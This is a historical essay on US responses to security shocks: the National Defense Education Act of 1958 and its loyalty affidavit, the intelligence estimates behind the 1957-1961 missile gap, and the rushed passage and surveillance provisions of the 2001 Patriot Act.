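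Some titles were tied much more closely to defense than others. States could use Title III grants only for science, mathematics and modern languages, and had to match most of the money. Title V paid for tests to find able pupils and for counselors to steer them toward college. Title VI paid up to half the cost of university centers for languages that the government, business or schools needed but few places taught. The centers could also teach the history, politics and anthropology of the regions where people spoke those languages. The federal government was therefore subsidizing area studies, the study of a world region across several disciplines, on security grounds.

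The loans were closer to general aid, open to any full-time student in need and in good standing. Students could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all, at 3 percent interest that began only when repayment was due. Colleges had to give special consideration to strong students who wanted to teach in schools, and to those with ability in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. A borrower who taught in a public school could have a tenth of the debt canceled for each year of service, up to half. The graduate fellowships, also open to any subject, went to students in new or expanded programs, with preference for those who wanted to become college teachers.

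Congress also tried to avoid the old fights over control and religion. The Act forbade federal officials to direct what schools taught, and it offered private schools loans for equipment, while public schools got grants. But federal money could still influence schools' choices. In a 1961 debate in the Congressional Record, a senator described a school whose beautiful library had no reference books because the district had spent its money on scientific equipment that earned matching funds. He expected other districts to hire a mathematics teacher when they needed an English teacher. The incentive was real, but one anecdote is not enough to establish how common such choices were.

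### The oath and the affidavit

Anyone who received a loan or payment under the Act had to swear allegiance to the United States and sign an affidavit denying belief in, membership in or support for any organization that believed in or taught the overthrow of the government by force or by illegal or unconstitutional methods. Many academics could accept the oath, which was a promise of loyalty, but the affidavit required students to disclaim a belief and placed them under suspicion because they needed money. The government was also investigating individual scientists in these years, but the affidavit and oath were required of every borrower.

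Accounts differ on who was responsible for the loyalty requirement. McClure blamed Roy James, a Republican committee aide who he thought wanted to impress Senator Barry Goldwater. James suggested the requirement to the committee's senior Republican, H. Alexander Smith, as the committee was finishing the bill, and Hill agreed to it, expecting to get rid of it later. The Harvard Crimson's *Misguided Patriotism* attributes the affidavit to Senator Karl Mundt. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same bill, or McClure may have misremembered after 25 years.

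Harvard withdrew from the loan program in November 1959. The Harvard Crimson's *Corporation Vote Rejects NDEA Student Loan* (1959) listed nine other colleges that had refused the money by then, including Yale, Princeton, Oberlin and Swarthmore. Oberlin returned $68,146. In *Divided by Loyalty*, Maher (2017) counted 32 colleges and universities that refused to join or withdrew between 1958 and 1962.

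The Harvard Crimson's *NDEA Loyalty Provisions Brought Fruitless Battle* (1961) reported that John F. Kennedy, then a senator on Hill's committee, called the requirements "worse than futile." A subversive would sign and take the money, while loyal students would take offense. In 1959 Kennedy won the committee's support for an amendment removing the requirement. Hill asked him to wait a day before sending it to the floor, but Kennedy refused, apparently without counting votes, and the Senate returned it to the committee. McClure suspected that Kennedy wanted a headline and professors' support for his presidential campaign.

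In June 1960 the Senate voted to end the affidavit, but it stayed in the law. Harvard's faculty voted unanimously in the fall of 1961 to continue the boycott, according to Crimson writer Braiterman. Congress dropped the affidavit in October 1962, when Kennedy was president. McClure recalled the repeal as a triumph of Kennedy's campaign, which places it about two years too early. Hill had accepted the requirement quickly at the end of a long session, and removing it took four years, even though some of the country's best-known universities were refusing federal money over it.

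### Why the effects are hard to measure

In 2005 the White House science office asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, how the Act had affected American science and technology, especially the supply of teachers. In *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) used existing data and historical texts to examine four of the Act's ten titles: loans, school equipment and instruction, fellowships, and guidance and testing. They concluded that these titles "contributed to general upward trends" while they were in force and helped students from a wider range of incomes attend and finish college.

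The second finding is plausible, since the loans were for students who needed money. But "contributed to" could describe a large effect or a very small one. College enrollment would have risen even without the 1958 law, because families had more money, the first children of the baby boom reached college age in the mid-1960s, and the Higher Education Act of 1965 provided further federal student aid.

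Comparing states does not isolate the law's effect, because Congress divided the loan money among them according to how many full-time college students each already had. States with more students would have received more money even if the loans had changed nobody's plans. The colleges that refused to take part are also a poor comparison. Harvard and Yale could attract students without federal loans, unlike a small college that depended on them. A researcher would need otherwise similar students, only some of whom could borrow, and a program open to most colleges from its first year provides few such comparisons.

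The effect of the fellowships is similarly hard to measure. A fellow who finished a doctorate and became a professor might have done so with other funding, so the number of successful fellows does not measure how many additional scholars the fellowships produced.

The Act's fellowships continued well beyond the original four years, and the National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) followed recipients from 15 years of awards. Maher describes the Act's loans as the precedent for expanding student lending in 1965. The programs that remain in the Act's chapter of the U.S. Code (2014) have had no funding for years. This looks something like Higgs's ratchet, since the emergency programs shrank but the larger federal role remained. But Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, treats the Act as the culmination of nearly a century of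 development. If she is right, some of that role would have grown without Sputnik.

### When the Pentagon withdrew from universities

Defense Department funding of university research offers better evidence of what happens when security-based funding declines. From 1945 to 1970 the department was one of the largest funders of university research and the most important in engineering and the physical sciences. Political pressure then cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and it never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) studies what followed.

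The economists compared early-career scientists who had Defense Department funding in 1970 with their peers. The funded scientists were more likely to leave universities, and many went into industry. The economists also examined total university output and patents that drew on scientific research, including patents in the technologies most exposed to the cuts. Universities ended up with fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Some of the scientists who had lost funding became more likely to patent. Overall, however, science-based innovation appears to have declined in the related technologies, and the American lead narrowed in fields that the Pentagon had supported.

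The military also lost out. Fewer new PhDs went to work in the defense industry. In the technologies most exposed to the cuts, defense patents based on science rose at first, then declined for a long time. Scientists who moved to industry brought their existing knowledge with them, so the cuts may have looked harmless or even beneficial at first. But universities were training fewer people to replace them, and that would take longer to show up in patents.

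The comparison with peers makes this stronger evidence than a graph of national trends, but it doesn't rule out other causes. Scientists with military funding were concentrated in certain fields, and some of the damage in those fields could have come from NASA, which was also spending less after the peak of Apollo. The military cuts also did not apply to the 1958 Act, whose loans and fellowships came through the Office of Education. Gross and colleagues show how universities can suffer when a large security funder withdraws, but not that education programs suffer in the same way.

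### Was the defense label worth it?

McClure called the name he had invented a "God-awful title" and thought that education should develop the mind and spirit, but he did not regret the name, because he could not see how anyone would attack a defense bill. He believed that the Act ended the opposition to federal aid in both parties and led to the large education laws of the 1960s. Braiterman recounts that even at Harvard, which had boycotted the loans, a Crimson editor wrote in 1963 that educators might one day thank "the powers that be for Sputnik." The editor hoped that Congress would move from a modest program to a much larger one.

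McClure probably claimed too much. Kennedy proposed a broader education bill as president and did not get it. McClure blamed members of Congress who disliked Kennedy, but Maher offers a more interesting explanation. In 1958, the defense label let progressives who wanted general aid and conservatives who wanted a short-term investment in defense support the same law while postponing their disagreement about the purpose of federal aid. The fight over loyalty then broke up that partnership.

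The critics' case against the "defense" label is strongest on its specific effects. The label helped to decide which subjects schools could buy equipment for and which languages universities should teach, and it made a political test for student borrowers easier to defend. Yet the loans and fellowships went well beyond military needs, and without the label the bill might have died in the House, as others had. Accepting it was probably worthwhile for anyone who wanted federal aid in 1958.

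The defense argument for federal aid was less certain to hold once the fear of Soviet science faded. When Congress passed a large program of aid to schools in 1965, its supporters relied on a different argument, which did not depend on what the Soviets were doing. McClure and Charles Lee, an aide to Senator Wayne Morse, had proposed that children in poor districts were entitled to federal help, much as veterans were under the GI Bill.

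## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The rocket that launched Sputnik also started a long argument about weapons. From 1957 to 1961, leading Democrats, Air Force generals and much of the press believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many ICBMs as the United States. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as a comparison between the American missiles then planned and "reasonable, although erroneous" estimates of future Soviet ones. Both numbers were forecasts, but Americans could check theirs against their own construction schedules.

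### Where 500 missiles came from

On August 27, 1957, Pravda printed *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957), a statement by the Soviet state news agency TASS. In December the American intelligence agencies issued a special National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a document that gives their agreed judgment and notes any dissents. In this estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they judged that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, and could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing from the same week, shows that the agencies had just moved the date for the first ICBMs up from 1960 or 1961.

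They had detected four launches from the ICBM test range, two of which had put up the Sputniks. They had no direct evidence of launch sites or of preparations for mass production. The body of the estimate explained that they had picked 500 arbitrarily, to see whether the Soviet economy could support such a program, and had no evidence that Moscow planned one. The conclusions, which also circulated separately, called the number arbitrary but did not mention the lack of evidence.

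The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the estimate of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier mistake about bombers, in a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the gap. In July 1955 American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying over Moscow. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many and that production would speed up, and official estimates soon projected 500 long-range bombers. CIA economists then worked out from tail numbers that the factory was building planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The bomber estimate collapsed around the time of Sputnik. In Kaplan's account, Air Force intelligence essentially reused the figure of 500 for ICBMs.

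The estimate of 500 Soviet missiles may have had some reasoning behind it. American targeting studies had suggested that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy their presumed targets, and the same reasoning could have produced 500 missiles. The number still reflected a belief about Soviet aims. Eisenhower noticed the resemblance to the earlier bomber gap. In 1958 he had his staff secretary find out what had become of that gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap.

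### Boasts, leaks and newspaper columns

Soviet secrecy made the estimates hard to check. Westerners could not travel in most of the country, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programs. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took advantage of this in February 1959 by announcing that his country had organized the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June presented the claim as fact. The analysts had some reason to believe it, since the 1957 test announcement had been true. But they believed an alarming boast while treating the absence of launch sites as inconclusive, which is one of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation.

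The Gaither report gave a more respectable reason for alarm. Eisenhower had asked a committee under Rowan Gaither to study civil defense, and in November 1957 it warned him that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) on the ground. Its recommendations included dispersing the bombers, keeping some in the air, and building hardened shelters. Kaplan points out that the committee could not have known how little evidence supported the missile estimates.

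Its argument did not depend on the Soviets having more missiles than the United States, because a fairly small force could wreck unprotected airfields. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, made the same point to a wider audience in a January 1959 article. But the argument still depended on the Soviets having a force of some size, and after 1958 RAND received its estimates of that force only from the Air Force. Its analysts tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles and thought these numbers cautious, unaware that the Army and Navy came to expect about 50.

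In the summer of 1958, the columnist Joseph Alsop published year-by-year forecasts of the missile gap. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the period, repeats his figures: no American ICBMs against 100 Soviet ones in 1959, 30 against 500 in 1960, 70 against 1,000 in 1961, and 130 against 1,500 in 1962. His American figures were close to the official plan, which called for 24 Atlas missiles by 1960 and 65 by 1961. His Soviet figures reached 500 at the earliest date the December estimate allowed, then rose beyond the estimate's range. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* observes that political argument tends to pick out one end of such a range.

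That same summer Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the Atlas, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington took him to see Allen Dulles at the CIA. Dulles had his staff investigate, and they found only six ICBM tests. Lanphier's sources may also have counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier replied that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy 100 missiles, since Convair's experience suggested that at least twenty were needed. He meant this as proof that the CIA had missed some tests, but it was also a good argument that the projection was wrong.

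### Lower estimates and louder dissents

Within a year, Dulles's own advisers had reached a similar view. In August 1959 he consulted a panel of missile experts led by Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. In November 1958 they had expected another 20 to 30 Soviet tests by July, but the Soviets had carried out about 15. The panel concluded that the program was proceeding at a deliberate pace rather than the crash pace suspected in the 1957 estimate.

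The next estimates were therefore lower. They also began to include launcher counts, because a missile without a launcher could not be fired in a first attack. The table shows each estimate's figure for Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid-1961, except for the main September figure, which is for September itself.

| Date of estimate | Main figure | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 missiles | No separate figure | No separate figure |
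| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | About 140 | 185 |
| August 1960 | 150 (the CIA's figure) | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | "A few" | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | No separate figure | About 50 |
| Later analysis | 4 | | |

The August 1960 figures come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack (1961)*, a CIA memorandum. The four real launchers were at Plesetsk, in northern Russia. The United States had put its first ICBMs into service in 1959, and by September 1961 it had a few dozen Atlas missiles, in addition to the missiles on its Polaris submarines. Any gap favored the Americans, and Bird and Bird think it probably had since 1959.

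The services disagreed most about what the Soviets wanted. In the February 1960 estimate, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most agencies thought the Soviets wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The Air Force's intelligence chief, General James Walsh, thought they wanted "decisive military superiority" and would have 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963 and 880 by mid-1964. Officers at Strategic Air Command suggested that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and monasteries.

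The Army and Navy made the most accurate estimates of the Soviet missile force, but most people at the CIA and in the Air Force dismissed them. Both services competed with the Air Force for money, so a low estimate served their interests, just as a high one served the Air Force's. Navy intelligence had also been slow to believe in the Soviet atomic bomb. These were fair reasons for suspicion, but they were not evidence about whether the missiles existed.

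British intelligence also made more accurate estimates of the Soviet ICBM program, working from much the same evidence. Its analysts started from different assumptions, which suggests that the American conclusion did not follow from the evidence alone. For most of these years, however, their estimates of the medium-range missiles that could reach Britain were relatively poor.

Congress did not welcome the lower estimates. On January 29, 1960, Lyndon Johnson began a closed Senate hearing by saying that the senators meant to find out why the method of measuring the Soviet threat had changed. A week earlier Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense, had explained that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was better, but the explanation sounded like an excuse. The senators cross-examined Dulles at length about lowering a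 projection that was still far too high. Scrutiny of estimates had increased since Sputnik, but nearly all of it fell on officials who lowered them. No senator knew that the original projection of 500 missiles had followed a mistaken estimate of Soviet bombers.

### How a capability became a deployment

The mistake took four steps, each of which sounded reasonable:

1. The Soviets had flown an ICBM and had a large industrial base, so they could build hundreds.
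2. Hundreds of missiles would threaten the American bomber force, so they would want hundreds.
3. They kept testing the R-7, so they intended to deploy it widely.
4. Nobody had found the deployed missiles, but nobody had looked everywhere, so they might be in the places that nobody had photographed.

The first step was correct, and the second was partly correct. The Soviets did eventually build hundreds of ICBMs, but the agencies had not considered that they might wait for a better missile. To estimate Soviet goals, the agencies calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would need to destroy SAC's bases. By August 1960, they conceded in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that the answers varied too much with the assumptions to be reliable. They kept using such strategic arguments because they had little else on which to base their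 estimates.

The third step failed because the R-7, though an excellent space rocket, was a poor weapon. It burned a super-cold propellant that crews could not leave in the tanks for long, and each launcher needed a huge amount of equipment. In about 1958, Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a few R-7s and speed up development of a smaller missile. The tests continued, and to outside observers they looked like preparation for a large force.

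The fourth step did the most to keep the estimates high. In a 1968 review included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), CIA official Howard Stoertz wrote that the estimators had decided they could not take a lack of firm evidence of deployment to mean that nothing had been deployed. This reasoning was sound for one or two sites but much weaker for a large program, as simple arithmetic shows.

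Suppose n missile complexes are scattered at random over the suitable territory, and analysts have photographed a share c of it well enough to recognize one. The chance that they have missed every complex is (1 − c)ⁿ. The complexes that analysts found in 1961 seemed to have eight launchers each, so 140 launchers would mean about 17 complexes. With a tenth of the territory covered, the chance of missing all 17 is about 17 percent. With a quarter covered, it is below 1 percent, though if there were only one complex, the chance of missing it would still be 75 percent. These shares are invented, and real sites are not scattered at random. Until 1961 analysts also did not know exactly what a deployed site looked like, which lowers c. Even so, finding nothing should have counted heavily against the highest projections, and more heavily with each flight.

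Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a Soviet program of 500 missiles might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who would be hard to hide. In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range. In a footnote to the August estimate, the Army's intelligence chief correctly argued that much of the direct evidence was negative and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation," though nobody could yet prove him right.

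### U-2s, Corona and a Soviet colonel

The U-2 had photographed the test ranges but not most of the places where the Soviets might have put missiles. Eisenhower had also suspended the flights for sixteen months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. On May 1, 1960, the Soviets shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended the program. His targets included Plesetsk, the only operational Soviet ICBM base, which he might otherwise have photographed.

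The Corona satellites replaced the U-2 just in time. Their first full success, in August 1960, came on the fourteenth attempt and yielded more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, and the first batch gave no direct evidence of ICBM deployment. A flight in December photographed an ICBM site, and analysts identified two complexes from better images in June and July 1961.

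By then analysts also had other clues. In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at the test range and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. American analysts gradually worked out that the Soviets were developing a successor to the R-7. In April 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had approached the West, met American and British officers for the first time. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically nonexistent, but that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. The June estimate fell by roughly half, but analysts did not cut it further on the word of one man.

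*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, an intelligence estimate of September 21, 1961, later printed by the Office of the Historian, put the Soviet ICBM force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still dissented, at about 50. The agencies now believed that they had good photographic coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they had learned that deployed sites looked much like those at the test ranges. They also confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. The Soviet missile force was therefore large, but few of its missiles could reach the United States. Four days after the estimate, Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a gap, reported that the Soviets had well under 50 ICBMs.

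### What Kennedy heard in 1960

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his presidential campaign. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that he had seen the intelligence, contrary to a familiar defense of him. Dulles briefed Kennedy for more than two hours on July 23, 1960, and briefed Johnson, his running mate, on July 28. Both briefings covered Soviet missiles and bombers. Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, and Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

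Dulles's letter to Eisenhower about the briefings does not record what numbers he gave. The estimate then in force projected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, while the American plan called for 65 Atlas missiles. In the new estimate, adopted on August 1, the CIA's own figure was 150. If Dulles accurately reported either projection, Kennedy could have concluded that a gap was coming. Only the Army and Navy's figure of 50 was below the planned American total. Eisenhower was confident that there was no dangerous gap, partly because of bombers and submarines and partly because he had doubts about the estimates, which he had not shared with his critics.

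Kennedy therefore knew more than his defenders used to claim, but nobody had shown him that the gap was false. Day thinks Kennedy could legitimately side with the Air Force while the question was open, and suggests comparing his speeches before and after July to see whether he softened the charge. The fairest criticism is that he presented one side of a dispute as settled. In February 1961, when the August estimate was still the official one, his secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. The White House disowned the remark.

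### A thousand Minutemen

By the time the estimate collapsed, the response to it was well under way. Bird and Bird report that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the government to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. In March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman, a solid-fueled ICBM that could be kept ready in an underground silo. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

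McNamara settled on 1,000 missiles in late 1964, about three years after U.S. intelligence lowered its estimate of the Soviet force, so Washington cannot have built that many because it thought the Soviets had as many. The Office of the Historian's document list *September 1961* shows that General Curtis LeMay did send his recommendations for the nuclear forces of 1963 to 1967 before the estimate fell, but only three days before, on September 18. In October 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies counted only 105 to 120 operational Soviet ICBM launchers.

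In a 1967 speech, McNamara explained the American missile buildup as insurance. The Soviets could have built a large force, he did not know whether they would, and missiles took years to produce. The September 1961 estimate gives this some support. It projected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963 and judged that the Soviets could then add 100 or even 150 a year, which would have given them roughly 475 to 725 by mid-1967. The agencies called this rate feasible but declined to forecast that far ahead. McNamara was planning for what the Soviets could build, much as the estimators had, but he could do so without claiming that the missiles existed.

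Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who worked in Kennedy's White House, emphasized bargaining. Some of Kennedy's staff thought fewer missiles would do, but McNamara was already fighting the Air Force over a new bomber and may have felt he could not also cut its missiles further. Gresham, writing in a popular military history magazine, reports that General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, pressed for about 10,000 Minutemen. A force of 1,000 seemed restrained by comparison.

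The two explanations are compatible. Insurance explains why McNamara wanted more missiles than the Soviets had, and bargaining better explains why he stopped at a number as round as 1,000. The missile gap probably mattered mainly because it raised the figure from which the bargaining started and made it awkward for Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, to build fewer missiles. Some of the missiles would have existed anyway, since the Air Force was developing Minuteman before he took office. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false gap set patterns in the arms race that lasted beyond the Cold War. That is plausible, but no one can say how many of the 1,000 missiles were due to the gap.

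### In defense of the estimators

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, defended them in a February 1961 note. He wrote that the evidence on Soviet missile tests was good, but that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that he would have preferred to give no numbers. He felt he had to give them because the ICBM was the one threat to which the United States had no answer. Stoertz added in 1968 that the agencies had neither published their estimates nor compared them with American forces, though politicians and journalists did.

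Kent was right that refusing to give numbers would have left the debate to the Air Force and Alsop. The risks were also unequal, since an overestimate would waste money while an underestimate might leave the bomber force open to destruction in a single morning. That danger justified precautions, but it did not make a large Soviet force more likely. The estimators could have called such a force improbable and still advised SAC to protect its bombers. SAC did disperse its bases and prepare to keep bombers in the air. It resisted the hardened shelters, which Kaplan attributes to a preference for measures that justified buying more aircraft.

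The estimates fell slowly, which is harder to excuse. Stoertz wrote that the estimators had meant to adjust them relatively gradually. Gradual adjustment protects an agency's credibility, but each new estimate keeps part of the old one's error. When Penkovsky's first report arrived, Inlow reflected that after three years of urgent collection the evidence of production and deployment "really hadn't been much."

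The agencies later made the opposite mistake. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* judged that the Soviet Union did not aim to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, estimates in the 1960s generally projected too few Soviet missiles because the agencies failed to recognize how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American deployments, including the 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

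## The September 11 attacks and the Patriot Act

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers fought back. Nearly 3,000 people died. Unlike the other shocks, this one was not the work of a rival government. The attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, a terrorist group that the Taliban sheltered in Afghanistan. They had no technology that the United States lacked, so the race after Sputnik offered no model for a response. The surprise came from an intelligence failure, because several agencies held pieces of the plot but had not put them together. The proposed remedies were mostly powers to collect more information and share it more freely.

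### Forty-five days

Attorney General John Ashcroft delivered the administration's bill to Congress on September 19 and wanted it passed by September 21. Patrick Leahy, the Vermont Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, was already drafting his own. Leahy said in a floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), that the two sides settled several disputes on September 30 and that the administration backed out over the next two days. Ashcroft testified before the committee for an hour and three-quarters, but senators had not received answers to their written questions by the final vote.

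The House Judiciary Committee was more orderly. Its Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, and its senior Democrat, John Conyers, negotiated a narrower bill, which the committee approved 36 to 0 on October 3 after more than six hours of debate (House Judiciary Committee, 2001). Some of the bill's new powers would have expired in 2003.

Senate leaders skipped the committee stage. On October 9 the majority leader, Tom Daschle, tried to pass the Senate's bill without debate or amendment (Holland, 2001, *Senator Blocks Attempt to Pass Bill*). Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat, blocked the attempt and got a debate. His amendments failed by wide margins, and on October 11 he cast the only vote against the bill, which passed 96 to 1.

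The next morning, House leaders replaced the committee's bill with a text based largely on the Senate's and barred amendments. In the debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 2975, PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001), David Obey complained that members had to vote blind on 140 pages. William Delahunt made the same complaint but put the length at 187 pages. Sensenbrenner replied that the Senate's text had been public for more than a week. His staff wrote in the House Judiciary Committee's *Description of the latest version of the PATRIOT Act* (2001) that most core provisions were very similar or identical to those in the committee's bill. But the new powers would now last up to five years instead of two. The House passed the substitute 337 to 79.

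Party leaders then worked out a final version in private, without the formal conference that Leahy and Conyers wanted. Sensenbrenner brought it to the floor on October 23, the day it was introduced, for about an hour of debate. Anthrax sent through the mail had closed the House offices. Conyers said his side had only two copies of the bill, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Congress Had No Time to Read the USA PATRIOT Act*. The House passed the bill 357 to 66 the next day, and the Senate passed it 98 to 1 on October 25. President George W. Bush signed it on October 26, 45 days after the attacks.

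Rudolph Giuliani, mayor of New York at the time, later said the law had passed after "six weeks of intense scrutiny and debate." A law professor called this revisionism in *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (History News Network, 2005). Members of Congress had argued over the main ideas for weeks, but very few could have checked the final wording. Conyers put a summary of the bill into the Congressional Record (2001) on October 23. According to the summary, the FBI would still need specific facts tying a person to a foreign power before it could demand certain records without a judge's approval. The law Congress passed had dropped that test.

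Congress took longer to pass a bill that dealt directly with how the hijackers had succeeded. On October 11 the Senate voted 100 to 0 to put airport screening under federal control and reinforce cockpit doors. PBS NewsHour's *Senate Approves Aviation Security, Anti-Terrorism Bills* (2001) reported that some House Republicans objected to making the screeners federal employees. Congress did not pass the final version until November.

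### What the law changed

Much of the Patriot Act amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Under FISA, a special court that meets in secret can approve wiretaps and searches aimed at foreign spies and terrorists. The government has to show less than it would in a criminal case, where it needs probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. Before the Patriot Act, the government had to show that its main purpose was gathering intelligence, so that prosecutors couldn't use FISA to avoid the criminal standard.

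The table compares the earlier rules with the new ones and with the administration's draft. The last column shows whether each provision would expire, or "sunset", at the end of 2005.

| Provision | Earlier rule | Patriot Act | Administration's draft | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215, records | The FBI could get a suspect's travel, hotel and car rental records | With a FISA court order, the FBI could get any business's records on anyone, if it sought them for a terrorism or espionage investigation | FBI demands without a court order | Yes |
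| Section 206, roving wiretaps | A FISA wiretap order covered a particular phone or line | The order could follow a person from phone to phone | Same | Yes |
| Section 213, delayed-notice searches | Some courts let investigators search first and tell the owner later | Investigators could do this in any federal criminal case if a court found that immediate notice might do harm | Delay whenever investigators saw fit | No |
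| Section 505, national security letters | The FBI could demand phone, bank and credit records without a judge if specific facts suggested a foreign agent | The records had only to be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, and heads of field offices could sign | A wider range of records | No |
| Section 218, purpose of surveillance | Intelligence had to be the main purpose | Intelligence had to be "a significant purpose" | Intelligence had to be "a purpose" | Yes |

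Roving wiretaps had been available in criminal cases since 1986, and the FBI had good reason to want them in intelligence cases too, because some suspects frequently changed cell phones. Representative Bobby Scott of Virginia worried that agents might also listen to other people who used the same phone, such as the next caller at a pay phone. He proposed that agents stop listening when the suspect left, but the House did not adopt the idea.

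Delayed-notice searches had less to do with terrorism. An owner who learns of a search weeks later has lost the chance to tell the police they have the wrong house. *Terrorism Legislation* (2001), a summary by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, notes that officers generally could not take anything during such a search unless the court found the seizure reasonably necessary.

Section 218 lowered the barrier between intelligence and criminal investigation. Prosecutors could now help direct FISA surveillance as long as gathering foreign intelligence remained a significant purpose. Other sections let criminal investigators give intelligence agencies what they learned from wiretaps and from grand juries, whose proceedings are normally secret. Leahy voted for the bill but warned that its definition of foreign intelligence was broad enough to cover an American's lawful business or political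 dealings with another country.

Congress also refused to let the administration use evidence from foreign wiretaps that would have been illegal in the United States, or freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before conviction. The administration had also asked for the power to hold immigrants indefinitely on suspicion of terrorism. Congress instead gave the attorney general seven days to charge them or let them go, though he could keep holding some of those he charged. Congress could not have made these substantial changes if it had met Ashcroft's two-day deadline.

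### What officials had wanted before

The long bill was ready eight days after the attacks, so it probably contained a good deal of older material. Feingold told the Senate that some provisions came from an FBI "wish list" that Congress had already rejected, and that the Justice Department had for years wanted the power to freeze assets.

Leahy gave a more awkward example. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases and a definition of domestic terrorism very similar to the one in the 2001 bill. The Senate killed his amendment, mostly with Republican votes, including one from Ashcroft, then a senator from Missouri.

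Members of Congress, like law enforcement agencies, had proposals waiting. Representative John LaFalce had introduced tougher rules against money laundering in the previous Congress, and they became part of the Patriot Act. His colleague Barney Frank recalled that the Bush administration had opposed such a crackdown before the attacks. The law also funded the still unfinished system for tracking foreign students that Congress had created in 1996.

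This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, but a proposal's age is poor evidence of its merit. Lieberman had been responding to a real terrorist attack, and roving wiretaps made more sense in 2001 than in 1986 because many more people had cell phones.

### Feingold's objections

Feingold, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on the Constitution, supported much of the bill, including faster hiring of FBI translators and tougher laws on biological weapons. He told Salon (2001) that he would have loved to vote for it but would not be "cowed by the name of the bill."

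Senator Russ Feingold mainly objected that many of the Patriot Act's powers were not limited to terrorism or to people suspected of it. Under section 215, he said, the FBI could get the medical or library records of someone who had merely sat next to a suspect on a plane. Another section let the owner of a computer network invite the police to monitor trespassers without a warrant. Feingold thought an employee who broke office rules by shopping for Christmas presents at work might count as a trespasser.

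He also expected Arabs, Muslims and South Asians to suffer most from any abuse. The FBI had already arrested Albader Al-Hazmi, a radiologist in San Antonio whose name resembled those of two hijackers. According to his lawyer, it took six days for lawyers to reach him. The FBI later released him.

Feingold was less persuasive on detention. He said the attorney general could hold immigrants on "mere suspicion." Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who supported the final bill with reservations, pointed out that the law required reasonable grounds and allowed a court to review the decision.

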